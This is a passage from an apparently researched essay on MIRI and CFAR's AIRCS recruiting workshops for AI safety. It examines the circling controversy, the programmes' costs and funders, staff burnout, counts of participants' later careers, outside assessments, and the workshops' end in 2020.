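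The CFAR staff member who defended circling said he met one kind of confusion extremely often at AIRCS and rarely at other workshops. Participants would ask whether they should replace their main goal in life with a list of ethical goals they had just heard about, or why having a goal was any reason to pursue it. He would point to a nearby tree and describe it at different levels, such as a member of a group of related organisms, the object in front of them, or an arrangement of particles. He wrote that it makes no sense to discuss whether a tree is strong without saying whether "strong" means that it is unlikely to fall over or that its molecules hold together tightly. In the same way, a goal may be good by the standards of one's society, by one's present preferences, or by those one would have after thinking longer. He said that talking this through often seemed to help. He was considering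 a class on it, but some engineers already objected in conversation that it sounded like philosophy.

CFAR also gave AIRCS participants two books to take home, part of Yudkowsky's Sequences and his novel about a scientifically minded Harry Potter.

In October 2021 a long online argument broke out about whether MIRI and CFAR had harmed people who worked for them or moved in their circles. An anonymous commenter, apparently a former CFAR employee, made a series of accusations, and several people who had worked there for years disputed many of them. Most of the accusations concerned the treatment of employees, but a few concerned the workshops. People who had worked for CFAR said it discouraged or prohibited staff from discussing psychedelic drugs with workshop participants. One of them said this was because the drugs could be destabilizing, and that experiments with sleep schedules were off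 limits too.

The commenter also wrote that people at CFAR's social gatherings had trouble telling whether they were at a party, in an interview or on trial. Duncan Sabien had not felt this himself, but he had a secure job and described himself as socially rather oblivious. He found it believable because CFAR blurred the lines between workshops, the parties after them and more exclusive events for alumni. ArthurRainbow had felt much the same by the fire in Bodega Bay, though the commenter was not writing about AIRCS in particular.

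Another accusation was that CFAR made its employees take part in circling, which left junior staff emotionally exposed in front of people with power over them. In her reply, Salamon brought up AIRCS unprompted. She now thought it had been a mistake to use circling as they did at workshops where some people were trying to get jobs. She wrote that something "pretty powerfully bad" could happen when people opened up about their inner lives while believing they had to please someone who was watching and had power over them. ArthurRainbow had made a very similar complaint almost two years earlier. Because Salamon was one of the people most responsible for the program, her reply is stronger evidence than his account alone that the problem was real.

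Salamon thought circling had also had "huge upsides" at AIRCS, though she did not describe them, and that with a good facilitator it would probably be fine at similar programs that did less recruiting. She objected to having participants open up to people who had power over them. If MIRI had given ArthurRainbow its answer before the workshop, as he suggested, he could have joined the same circles without anything he said affecting that answer.

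## What the programs cost and who paid

Both programs were free to participants. MIRI also paid for everyone's travel to AIRCS, while only some participants in the 2015 and 2016 summer programs could get help with fares.

### MIRI's spending

MIRI expected to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million. AIRCS was one of the main reasons, but MIRI did not say how much it cost. About $170,000 of the extra program spending went to internships for nine people, who stayed two and a half months on average. Another $54,000 went to two people retraining to work on AI safety, and most of the rest went to AIRCS. MIRI also spent about $300,000 more than planned on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office.

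AIRCS probably accounted for less than about $425,000 of the roughly $950,000 that MIRI overspent. Subtracting the internships, the retraining grants and the office leaves about $425,000, and some of that paid for visa lawyers, raises for staff on low salaries and small overruns elsewhere.

There is a rough lower limit too. Late in 2018, MIRI listed the main uses of its unexpected money in order of cost and put recruiting, which included AIRCS and the internships, ahead of the office. If the final accounts kept that order, AIRCS accounted for at least $130,000. MIRI counted eight AIRCS workshops that year, so the extra spending was between $16,000 and $53,000 per workshop. With 15 participants at each, that is roughly $1,100 to $3,500 per person, a believable amount for a flight and several days of food and lodging.

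Neither limit is firm, because both count only spending above MIRI's projection. MIRI made that projection about two months before the first workshop, so it may already have budgeted something for AIRCS. AIRCS could also have cost more than the upper limit if MIRI spent less than planned on something else, such as salaries for researchers it had not yet found.

The estimate also leaves out MIRI staff time, such as Buck Shlegeris's recruiting work and the month or more that Edward Kmett spent at workshops. An estimate of the cost per hire would have to include this time, which was probably quite valuable because MIRI was so short of researchers.

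The clearest figure for the summer program is CFAR's $85,000 fee in 2015. With at least 14 participants, the fee was at most about $6,000 per person for the three weeks, excluding running costs.

### CFAR's share

MIRI paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run the workshops. CFAR paid some of the bills first and then claimed reimbursement. In its *Financial Overview*, published in December 2019, CFAR wrote that as of 1 December it still expected roughly $215,000 from MIRI for AIRCS and the summer program. MIRI may already have paid for some of that year's workshops, so this may not be the total for the year. CFAR's *Official Records* page lists MIRI among the sources of its recent grants, "for programs targeting AI Safety researchers", but gives no amount.

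CFAR contributed mainly by spending a third of its staff time on AIRCS. In 2018 and 2019, half of its workshop output went to AIRCS and the summer program together. Both shares are consistent with the 2019 schedule. CFAR expected to run or help run just over 100 days of workshops that year, including 32 days of AIRCS (eight four-day workshops) and about 15 days of the summer program.

CFAR spent $2.6 million in 2018, about a quarter of it ($650,000) on salaries. It estimated that a third of its staff time went to AIRCS, so a fair guess at the yearly cost of that work is a little over $200,000. The figure is uncertain because CFAR based its estimate of staff time largely on how many workshops of each type it held, and because some staff were surely paid more than others.

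AIRCS mostly took the place of other CFAR programs, because CFAR had kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant for three years. Some of those programs would have been for the general public and would have brought in fees.

### The house in Bodega Bay

CFAR used to rent a venue for each event. In 2017 this cost almost $500,000, about a third of its budget and more than anything except payroll. CFAR (2017) put the average at $41,000 a month for about ten workshop days, or roughly $4,100 a day. At that rate, a four-day AIRCS workshop would have cost more than $16,000 in rent. Staff also spent about 80 hours setting up and clearing away each workshop, time that CFAR valued at $3,000, or $37.50 an hour.

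CFAR expected the mortgage and maintenance on its own house to cost between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, however many workshops it held. It could leave supplies there and hire cleaners, and it predicted that the cost of adding one more workshop would fall by more than half. The house it bought in Bodega Bay was ready by August 2018, after a few months of renovation and decorating. According to CFAR's *Venue* page, the house has 12 bedrooms with 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people, and other groups can rent it. This was far more room than an AIRCS workshop needed. The first few workshops must have taken place elsewhere, so the house saved CFAR less money in 2018 than in 2019.

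CFAR made two estimates of the yearly savings from the house. The cautious one, $380,000, was the old rent minus the expected cost of the house. The other, nearly $600,000, added the staff time saved and assumed that CFAR would hold a third more workshops. The second estimate is too high because it counts rent saved on workshops that CFAR would not have held without the house. It is also slightly inconsistent, since it values the staff time for 27 major programs, which is 50% more than the 18 CFAR held in 2017, not a third more. CFAR's workshop days did not increase, so the first estimate is the better guide.

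In 2018, CFAR spent just over $1 million, about 40% of its spending that year, on buying and renovating the house. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, granted $800,000 for the down payment. Saving $380,000 a year, CFAR would have needed almost three years to recover what it spent on the house in 2018, but the workshops stopped after about a year and a half. CFAR still owned the house, so the down payment was not simply lost.

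Neither organization skimped on the workshops themselves. In an online question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*, a CFAR staff member recommended always buying too much food. He thought running out of something participants wanted hurt a workshop more than leftovers hurt the budget.

### Who gave the money

MIRI had been short of money in 2016, but by 2018 it had more than it had planned for. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, 42% of it in cryptocurrency, much of which was donated near a market high that December. MIRI (2018) said it had used this "bonus" support to recruit more widely. AIRCS therefore grew as large as it did partly because some of MIRI's donors held cryptocurrency when its price rose.

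Open Philanthropy, another large donor to MIRI, was by this time aiming to cover about half of MIRI's yearly budget, and MIRI expected to use the money mostly for salaries. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in general support, which was 45% of what MIRI had planned to spend but only a third of what it actually spent. Other donors, or MIRI's savings from the year before, must have paid for most of the growth. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for the retraining program.

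Open Philanthropy supported CFAR at the same time, so it indirectly helped pay for both organizations' shares of the joint programs. In January 2018, a month before the first AIRCS workshop, it recommended $1 million to CFAR over two years. Open Philanthropy had doubted CFAR's management in 2016 but thought CFAR had since largely met its goals for becoming better organized. It was mainly interested in workshops that drew talented people toward effective altruism and more useful careers, and it noted that CFAR particularly wanted to find people to work on AI risk. It planned to judge the grant mainly by whether CFAR could show that its programs had improved people's careers. Open Philanthropy did not mention AIRCS, although the program was well suited to that test.

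The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-term future, also supported both organizations. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $150,000 grant to CFAR with a payout date of 21 March 2019. CFAR was short of money because it had not held a fundraiser in 2018, after allegations that a member of its community had seriously harmed others. According to Timelines Wiki's summary, Oliver Habryka, the fund manager responsible, said the grant would get CFAR through the next few months without major cuts.

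That August the Long-Term Future Fund recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which a private donor paid instead. In its application, which the fund quoted, CFAR described AIRCS and the summer program as workshops for recruiting programmers and mathematicians to AI safety organizations. It called recruitment its most "legible" form of impact, meaning the easiest for outsiders to see and check, and probably its most important.

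Habryka was satisfied with CFAR's record in recruitment and training but found its long-term plans hard to follow. He contrasted it with a charity that buys bednets to protect people from malaria, whose donors can check that it bought the nets and handed them out. He thought CFAR was more like a charity whose staff can spend money on whatever they think best, so donors have to decide whether they trust the staff. He wanted CFAR to be somewhat easier to understand, but also thought that organizations judged by simple measures tend to start working for the measures. He ultimately relied on his trust in Anna Salamon and others at CFAR, and on important decisions of his own that CFAR's events had helped him make. He admitted that this evidence probably would not persuade anyone else.

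Habryka was also not a complete outsider, because he worked on LessWrong, which was legally part of CFAR but had its own funding and management. He said little about AIRCS specifically, and his recommendation is better evidence of CFAR's reputation among people who knew it well than of the workshops' value for money.

CFAR also received two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. The fund's process generally favored projects that excited at least one of its advisers over projects that all of them liked. According to its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), the recommendations therefore did not represent the advisers' average opinion. The grants show only that CFAR had at least one strong supporter there.

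| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1,000,000 over two years |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $1.4 million, including $150,000 for retraining |
| 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | MIRI | $529,000 in two grants |
| 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | CFAR | About $1.1 million, including $800,000 for the house |
| Spring 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | CFAR | $150,000 |
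| August 2019 | Private donor, after the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendation | CFAR | $150,000 |
| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CFAR | $110,000 |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CFAR | $150,000 |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $375,000 |

Most of this money was general support, so CFAR and MIRI could decide how much to spend on the joint programs. Such grants made up 84% of the roughly $1.5 million CFAR received in the first eleven months of 2019, and workshop revenue made up the rest.

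Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020) dates the last grant in the table, an "exit grant", to February 2020. Open Philanthropy said the grant would provide about a year of operating support and did not explain why it was ending its funding. CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the $375,000 grant would have covered little more than three months of its full costs. In December 2019 CFAR thought it had enough money for about twelve months, counting the grants it expected and what MIRI owed it, but preferred to have enough for eighteen. Its winter fundraiser brought in about $226,000, just above its $200,000 target and well below the $650,000 it had hoped for at best.

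### Burnout

Workshops were also hard on the people who ran them. CFAR's staff typically spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours and sometimes stayed up late to deal with a sudden problem. Dan Keys, who had been at CFAR since 2012 and analyzed its data, spent about 16 weeks of 2019 helping to run workshops, including AIRCS workshops.

By December 2019, 13 long-term employees had left CFAR, and five of them said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. The count covers all of CFAR's work since it began, and some of the 13 almost certainly left before AIRCS existed. Keys thought some of the early staff had left because they were burned out, some because they felt they had learned most of what they could, and some because they wanted a life with room for other things or had found other projects they cared about.

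AIRCS may still have added to the strain. CFAR ran about as many workshop days in 2019 as in 2017 and 2018 with considerably fewer staff, so each person probably had more to do. CFAR admitted that its staff had little time left to learn or get better at their jobs. For 2020, it was considering three periods of three months' work, each followed by a month's sabbatical.

One reader suggested that CFAR needed more people to handle logistics. A former employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, replied that a lack of staff had little to do with the problem. He had taken over from someone who burned out, and was fairly burned out himself when he left in October 2018. Another commenter thought that frequent burnout usually came from an organization's culture, which extra staff could not fix.

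## Careers after the workshops: the counts and what they show

In updates published in 2019, CFAR and MIRI gave three counts of AIRCS participants who had gone on to work in AI safety. None of these updates included a similar count for the summer program, so it is much harder to say how many summer fellows after 2015 changed careers.

### Three counts in one year

| Published | Counted by | Whom they counted | Jobs and internships | Credit given to AIRCS |
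|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | MIRI | Participants in the eight workshops of 2018 | One full-time job and four internships at MIRI; about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year; several jobs at other safety organizations | No estimate |
| August 2019 | CFAR | Everyone who had attended since February 2018 | Eight new full-time jobs in AI safety; several internships | Roughly half said AIRCS played a "substantial role" |
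| December 2019 | CFAR | Everyone who had attended since February 2018 | Twelve jobs or internships in technical safety research; six people hired by MIRI | A "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the twelve |

The counts differ partly because the organizers counted different things. In May, MIRI looked only at people who had attended in 2018, and gave exact numbers only for those who had joined MIRI. In August, CFAR counted full-time jobs anywhere in AI safety. In December, CFAR included internships but counted only technical research. Someone who took an administrative job at a safety organization could be in the August count but not the December one.

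The rise from eight to twelve could come from counting internships, rather than from four more people finding jobs that autumn. Several participants had already gone into internships by August, and adding three or four of them to the eight jobs gives eleven or twelve. The growth at MIRI is clearer, from one full-time hire in the May count to six hires in December, though some of the six may have been interns first. MIRI had nine research interns in 2018, and by May 2019 it was interested in hiring three of them and had made formal offers to two.

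The two estimates of how much credit AIRCS deserves are less comparable than they look, because they used different judges and different standards. In August, alumni said whether AIRCS had played a substantial role, and about four of the eight said it had. In December, CFAR judged as best it could whether the role was more than trivial. Someone who had already decided to work on alignment and heard about an opening over dinner at a workshop in Bodega Bay would meet the December standard, but few people would call the workshop's role substantial. Under this lower standard, CFAR could credit AIRCS with three-quarters of the outcomes instead of half.

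Three of the twelve had left their positions by December and were not working as alignment researchers, though CFAR thought some might return. Two of these positions were internships, which are normally temporary, and one was a full-time job. CFAR did not say whether AIRCS had played a role in these three cases, so the number of people still in positions that AIRCS had helped them reach could be anywhere from six to nine.

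### MIRI's new staff

In the same month that CFAR counted six AIRCS graduates hired by MIRI, MIRI reported that its research staff had grown by eight in two years. These counts appear to show that three-quarters of the new researchers had attended the workshops.

The real share could be lower. A net growth of eight means more than eight hires if anyone left, and CFAR did not say that all six were researchers. CFAR may also have counted Seraphina Nix, who was about to graduate from Oberlin College and was due to become MIRI's ninth new researcher in February. MIRI named her and two other recent recruits, the software engineer Jeremy Schlatter and the independent researcher Rafe Kennedy, but did not say which of them had attended AIRCS. Evan Hubinger, who had also just joined, came to know MIRI through an internship and the summer program. Even so, AIRCS was clearly MIRI's main source of new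 staff, and MIRI called the workshops the best way it knew to get people started toward this kind of research.

But MIRI also used AIRCS as part of its hiring process. The logician ArthurRainbow had applied for a job, taken a quiz and had two interviews before MIRI invited him to a workshop. If MIRI had hired him, he would have counted as an AIRCS graduate, although he had found MIRI on his own. So the number of hires who attended a workshop doesn't show how many MIRI found through one, and neither organization said how many of the six had applied before they attended.

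CFAR claimed that AIRCS was useful as an interview, because MIRI came to know candidates better at the workshops and so probably made better hires. If so, some of the value of AIRCS came from helping MIRI turn people down, which a count of hires doesn't measure. For example, Buck Shlegeris was unsure about ArthurRainbow before the workshop and decided against him after it, which may have spared both sides a few unhappy months.

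### About one place in twenty

MIRI counted eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. With about 15 participants at each, that makes

16 × 15 = 240 places

and twelve jobs or internships are 5% of 240. The nine outcomes for which CFAR gave AIRCS some credit are just under 4%, and the six hires at MIRI are 2.5%.

These are percentages of places, and some people took more than one. If r is the fraction of places that went to people who had been before, the share of people who found a job or internship is

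12 / (240 × (1 − r))

In the summer of 2019, CFAR and MIRI held one workshop just for alumni. If it was the usual size and nobody else came back, 225 people attended and 5.3% of them found such work. If returning participants took a quarter of all places, 180 people attended and the share was 6.7%; if they took a third, 160 people attended and the share was 7.5%. Accounting for returning participants therefore raises the share somewhat, but it would take a large number of them to double it.

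The time since the workshop could matter more. Someone who attended in November 2019 had little time to change jobs by December, and CFAR said that earlier programs of this kind had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. The 2018 participants had longer. They filled about 120 places, and by May 2019 five of them (about 4%) had taken jobs or internships at MIRI. If "several" jobs elsewhere means three or four, the share rises to about 7%. If all ten people with good prospects had joined MIRI as well, and none was already an intern there, the share would have been about 15%. They can't all have joined by December, because MIRI had hired only five more AIRCS graduates by then.

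A later count would also have to subtract people who left. One full-time job and two internships had already ended after less than two years, so counting everyone who ever took a position would overstate how many researchers the field kept.

Whether 5% is a good result depends on who attended. The organizers looked for people with unusual technical ability and an interest in the subject, including some who had already applied to MIRI. Nearly 5% of that group might have entered the field without a workshop. The result would be much more surprising if the organizers had picked 240 programmers at random and twelve had gone into alignment research after four days each.

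### 38 of 66 researchers

In December 2019, CFAR published a broader count of 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the alignment teams at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. It claimed that 38 of them (58%) had attended a workshop of some sort, and that workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15 (23%).

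This claim covers all of CFAR's workshops, including the mainline workshops for the public, so it isn't a result for AIRCS or the summer program alone. AIRCS could account for at most nine of the 15 careers, and may well account for fewer, because the nine could include people who had since left the field or who worked somewhere else.

The figure of 38 is also weak evidence that the workshops led people into alignment research, because some of these people were probably alignment researchers before they attended. CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's own researchers in November 2017, according to Timelines Wiki, and later held one at the Future of Humanity Institute. CFAR and MIRI were so close that most people at MIRI would eventually have attended a workshop. MIRI had about 19 researchers at the time. If all of them had attended, they would make up half of the 38, and the share at the other four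 organizations would be 19 of 47, or 40%, which is still a lot of people for one small nonprofit to have taught.

CFAR had given the Long-Term Future Fund other figures in August, listing 24 people who had decided to work on AI safety after attending a CFAR program. Of these, 16 were at MIRI, three at OpenAI, two at CHAI, and one each at DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason. CFAR also said that 27% of the people at the Future of Life Institute's 2019 conference in Puerto Rico had been to one of its workshops. This is less than half the 58% at the five organizations, probably because the conference drew people from well beyond them. CFAR admitted that "technical alignment researcher" was a fuzzy category and said it had picked the five because they seemed a natural group. MIRI, its closest partner, employed more than a quarter of the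 researchers in that group.

### Would they have taken the jobs anyway?

The important number is how many people worked on alignment who would otherwise have done something else. Suppose each person who took a job had some probability p of taking a similar one without the workshop. The workshop's expected effect is then the sum of 1 − p across those people. For the nine people whose careers AIRCS influenced, the expected effect is six additional researchers if p was one in three for each, and three if p was two in three. It is nine only if none of them would have taken a similar job without AIRCS, which CFAR did not claim.

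Nobody knows p, as CFAR itself acknowledged. It wrote that even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if they had never met. Participants' own reports are the main evidence, and they could be wrong in either direction. Someone who has spent four intense days with people they liked may overestimate how much those days influenced them, especially if some of those people are now colleagues. But many participants told CFAR that a workshop had somehow made them comfortable with seriously considering alignment work, and CFAR could not tell how. Such a vague influence is easy to forget when someone later asks why they changed jobs.

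AIRCS participants were also interested enough beforehand to give up several days, and one of those ArthurRainbow met was doing a doctorate related to AI safety. Such people were much more likely than other programmers to end up in the field even without the workshop. A fair test would compare them with similar people who did not attend, such as applicants who were nearly invited or people who accepted a place but couldn't travel. Those groups would have been small, but a difference of even a few careers would have been better evidence than participants' impressions. CFAR offered no such comparison with its figures.

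Careers also have more than one cause. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician whom CFAR presented as a case study in early 2017, attended a CFAR workshop in 2012 while undecided between academia and data science. He said it helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley and brought him closer to people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's own workshops, helped write a paper, and joined MIRI's staff in 2015. CFAR can fairly claim part of the credit, as can MIRI's workshops and his coauthors. An AIRCS participant who first heard of MIRI from a friend, then attended a workshop and did an internship, has a similar history. If each program counts every career in which it had a non-trivial role, the same researcher can appear in several programs' totals.

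CFAR had faced the same problem in its earlier impact report (CFAR, 2017). Its staff surveyed all alumni, asking whether their good effect on the world had grown because of CFAR and what they now did differently, and then coded each answer by hand. They also interviewed alumni who seemed to be doing especially important work, which can turn up impressive stories but is a poor way to find out how common they are. A reader asked how CFAR had decided that it had "affected" someone's path, and whether it was enough for the person to say so, a question that also applies to the term "non-trivial" in 2019.

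CFAR promised to explain its 2019 estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data". In *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, Telleen-Lawton (2019) told readers on 30 December to expect posts about metrics from Dan Keys soon. If the data came out, they are not easy to find. CFAR also hoped to hire someone to help Keys collect and analyze data, and was setting up an outside board to publish reviews of its progress. So it took the problem seriously, but it made the estimates before the means of checking them were in place.

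Somebody who joined MIRI because of AIRCS probably added to its staff rather than displacing another candidate, as can happen when an organization has a fixed number of jobs. MIRI had wanted about ten new researchers and ended up with eight, and it had money for more. Without AIRCS, though, that person might have worked on alignment elsewhere.

AIRCS plausibly brought a few people into the field who would not have come otherwise, or not as soon. Roughly half of the eight people with full-time jobs said it had played a substantial role, and people deciding whether to leave a career for an obscure one can be swayed by meeting those who have done it. The evidence CFAR published is too weak to show that the effect by the end of 2019 was much larger.

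### The price of a hire

MIRI never published what AIRCS cost, so nobody can work out the full cost per hire from its accounts. CFAR's staff time gives a rough minimum. It cost a little over $200,000 a year, or about $400,000 for 2018 and 2019. That is about $67,000 for each of the six MIRI hires, or $44,000 for each of the nine outcomes AIRCS had influenced. If AIRCS really added only three researchers, the minimum is more than $130,000 each. These figures exclude flights, food and the time of MIRI's researchers.

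For some hires, the cost would also include an internship. Four of the 2018 participants became interns at MIRI, which spent about $170,000 more than planned on its nine interns that year, or about $19,000 each. If someone was hired after both a workshop and an internship, neither should be assigned the whole cost of the hire or all the credit for it.

Carroll Wainwright, one of two people who shared $54,000 in retraining grants from MIRI, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together to discuss how to use AI responsibly. One case is too few to compare the grants' cost per career change with that of AIRCS, and Wainwright might have made the change without a grant.

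### Assessments from outside

Oliver Habryka, who wrote about CFAR for the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), was "quite positive" about the programmer workshops. He liked that they could focus almost entirely on forming accurate beliefs, which he valued more than CFAR's advice on getting things done. He doubted that a donation to CFAR would affect the workshops much, because he expected MIRI to pay for them anyway, but they still needed CFAR to survive and supply instructors. He worried about this because CFAR's founders and many early staff had left or stepped back, and he thought it was struggling to attract very talented people. He disclosed a tie to CFAR through LessWrong.

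Another reviewer of AI safety organizations considered the shortage of technically talented people one of the field's main problems, and thought workshops like these were a very valuable way for such people to enter it. Both reviewers gave reasons to expect AIRCS to work, but didn't test whether it had.

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy came closer to a test by surveying people who did, or wanted to do, work to protect humanity's long-term future. It invited 242 people whom it or its advisers thought especially promising, offered each $200 for completing the survey, and got answers from 217. It guessed that the typical respondent spent about three hours on the questions.

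Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they could expect to do, and chose the four most important factors. These could be anything, including a parent or a medical degree. They then saw a list of 34 organizations, writings and places for discussion, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for harm. It was more suspicious of answers prompted by the list, because people who see an organization's name may answer whether they like it instead of whether it helped them, a kind of question substitution that AIRCS taught people to notice.

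Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put CFAR among their four factors, but answers varied so much that it still ranked fourth among all the people, organizations and writings that Open Philanthropy tracked. CFAR did less well on other measures. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed it overall in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong, below groups such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Future of Humanity Institute.

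Open Philanthropy attributed CFAR's position partly to AIRCS and the summer program. When a respondent named either program, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to MIRI and half to CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended. Such answers were among the most common reasons for splitting credit, even in the open part of the survey, so some respondents thought of one of the programs without prompting and ranked it among the four most important influences on their lives. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many. Because it divided the credit, neither organization's score shows how well the joint programs did as a whole.

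The survey probably missed much of what AIRCS did. Most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, and people often became known to Open Philanthropy's advisers two to four years after first hearing about these ideas. Someone who first heard about AI risk at a workshop in 2019 would have had little chance of being invited to take the survey.

The survey was also poor at detecting harm or failure because, as Rose pointed out, the respondents were mainly success stories. A programmer who found AIRCS off-putting and went back to web development would not have been among them. Even so, respondents were more likely to report negative feelings and effects for groups and writings connected with the rationality community than for others, though there were exceptions.

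The survey was not wholly independent of the organizations either. Some of the advisers who suggested people worked at organizations on the list, and leaders of several, including MIRI and CFAR, commented on the design. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named something from the list among their four factors, but ranked something else above it once they saw the list. The survey is still better evidence than CFAR's own counts that these programs mattered to people with promising careers, because CFAR neither chose the respondents nor coded their answers, but it can't show how many of those careers would have happened anyway.

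Open Philanthropy also let CFAR use the survey to learn about its effect on particular people, but left those answers out of its own report. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had said it would judge its 2018 grant to CFAR mainly by evidence of better careers. The survey results can't be why Open Philanthropy stopped funding CFAR, because it made its exit grant seven months before the survey began.

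### Where they went, and what MIRI's research was worth

By December 2019, AIRCS graduates had accepted positions at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. CFAR did not name the graduates. If the six MIRI hires were all among the twelve people in technical research, at most six of the twelve had gone elsewhere.

CFAR concluded that its work had helped MIRI far more than anyone else, and that people who thought little of MIRI's research should rate CFAR's impact correspondingly lower. Open Philanthropy had already done so when it lowered its estimate of the value of extra researchers at MIRI.

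There was some reason to do so in 2019 as well. MIRI had hired programmers mostly for its new line of research, and in December Nate Soares reported that he felt a little less confused every week, which he took as a sign of steady progress, but was disappointed that exciting results were taking longer than he had expected. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders could not judge what its new staff were achieving, and it later changed its strategy.

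Habryka was more optimistic about MIRI. One reason was its work on logical uncertainty, which had produced a single algorithm that learns sensible probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. The algorithm surprised him, and he took it as evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress, though he was unsure how useful it would be. He also trusted MIRI's core staff because they had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status. ArthurRainbow had found the same argument persuasive, but sincere people can still do research that leads nowhere. The fund gave MIRI only $50,000 in that round because Habryka thought more money would make less difference, given how much MIRI already had.

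CFAR guessed that about half of its total impact was unrelated to career changes. It believed, for example, that AIRCS and the summer program gave people a technical education in alignment that was still rare and helped them meet useful collaborators. Some of this would have been valuable even if MIRI's own research failed. CFAR admitted that its evidence for these benefits was harder for others to check. Its guess also doesn't show how large the benefits were, because nobody knows the size of the half that came from career changes.

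People also change jobs, so a recruit's value depends less on the value of MIRI's research. A count made in December 2019 would have put Hubinger at MIRI, but he later moved to Anthropic. Someone who thinks MIRI's mathematics was a dead end could still think his career was a good result of the summer program. His career suggests that a recruit can remain valuable even if MIRI's plans don't last, but it is weaker evidence of what usually happened to participants, because he is one of the program's most successful alumni and was already a MIRI intern when he attended.

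## The stop in 2020 and what followed

At the end of 2019, MIRI was planning ten AIRCS workshops for 2020. It held at most the first few, since it says the most recent workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. The 2019 summer program was also the last one.

In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural places. CFAR's work depended on bringing people together in one house, and it announced a pause on 11 June, according to Timelines Wiki. In reply to the EA Forum question *How is it going with CFAR?*, Adam Scholl, a CFAR instructor, wrote that the staff were on sabbatical, reading and learning things they normally had no time for. CFAR had planned to take a couple of months off that year anyway. It was considering online workshops, mentoring by video call or helping other organizations, and by late September it was trying out a coaching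 program.

Open Philanthropy, an important funder of CFAR, made its $375,000 exit grant to the organization in February 2020, before the pandemic stopped the workshops. Its reason for interest in the workshops was the same as in 2018, the hope that they would lead to better careers. It still gave CFAR $700,000 in 2022 for SPARC, a summer program for high school students. The exit grant can't have ended AIRCS by itself, because MIRI paid the workshops' direct expenses, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

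### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had money for more workshops, but by the end of 2020 it had lost its main reason for holding them. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The research was also moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a project this slow should be replaced by one with a real chance of shaping the first human-level AI systems. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) presented the decision to scale back the research as its biggest news of the year.

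MIRI had recruited programmers mainly for this research, which it later called "engineering-heavy". Some of the staff who had worked on it left because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the project or turned to new experiments. Malo Bourgon, who wrote the update, did not say how many left or whether any had come through AIRCS. Some of the six AIRCS graduates whom CFAR counted as MIRI hires in 2019 may have left.

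MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. But it didn't know what kind of researcher it would need next. It might pursue several approaches to alignment, commit to a single new one, or continue some of the 2017 ideas in another form.

This partly supports the suspicion of Viktoriya, the programmer who waited in vain for MIRI to resume hiring, that it no longer needed programmers. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, she recalls that MIRI left its advertisement for a software engineer unchanged until she complained in February 2021, then added a note that the pandemic had slowed hiring. By then MIRI had given up on the project that most needed engineers. But she was probably wrong to guess that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020. It had been planning ten workshops two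 months earlier, and it said its researchers came to the change of direction while working away from Berkeley.

The change explains less about the summer program, because MIRI continued the kind of mathematical research that the program had taught. This research included MIRI's favorite public results of 2020, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoners whose list of possible explanations may not include the true one. Both would have fitted easily into a summer program on embedded agency.

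Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside, where they had the kind of productive conversations they associated with short research retreats. MIRI hoped to make this arrangement permanent, perhaps outside the Bay Area. That would help the existing staff but would not bring in newcomers.

The notice on the AIRCS page reads, "As of 2023, we aren't currently actively planning any AIRCS workshops". MIRI left open the possibility of more events, but there is no sign that it has held another AIRCS workshop or summer program since, including in 2025 and 2026.

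### Salamon's second thoughts

CFAR was holding in-person workshops again by 2022, so the pandemic can't explain why it stayed away from this work for so long. CFAR (2025) says that after early 2020 it declared "narrative bankruptcy", apparently meaning that it no longer believed its own account of what it was doing. In 2020, Anna Salamon changed her mind about much of her work, including recruiting for MIRI.

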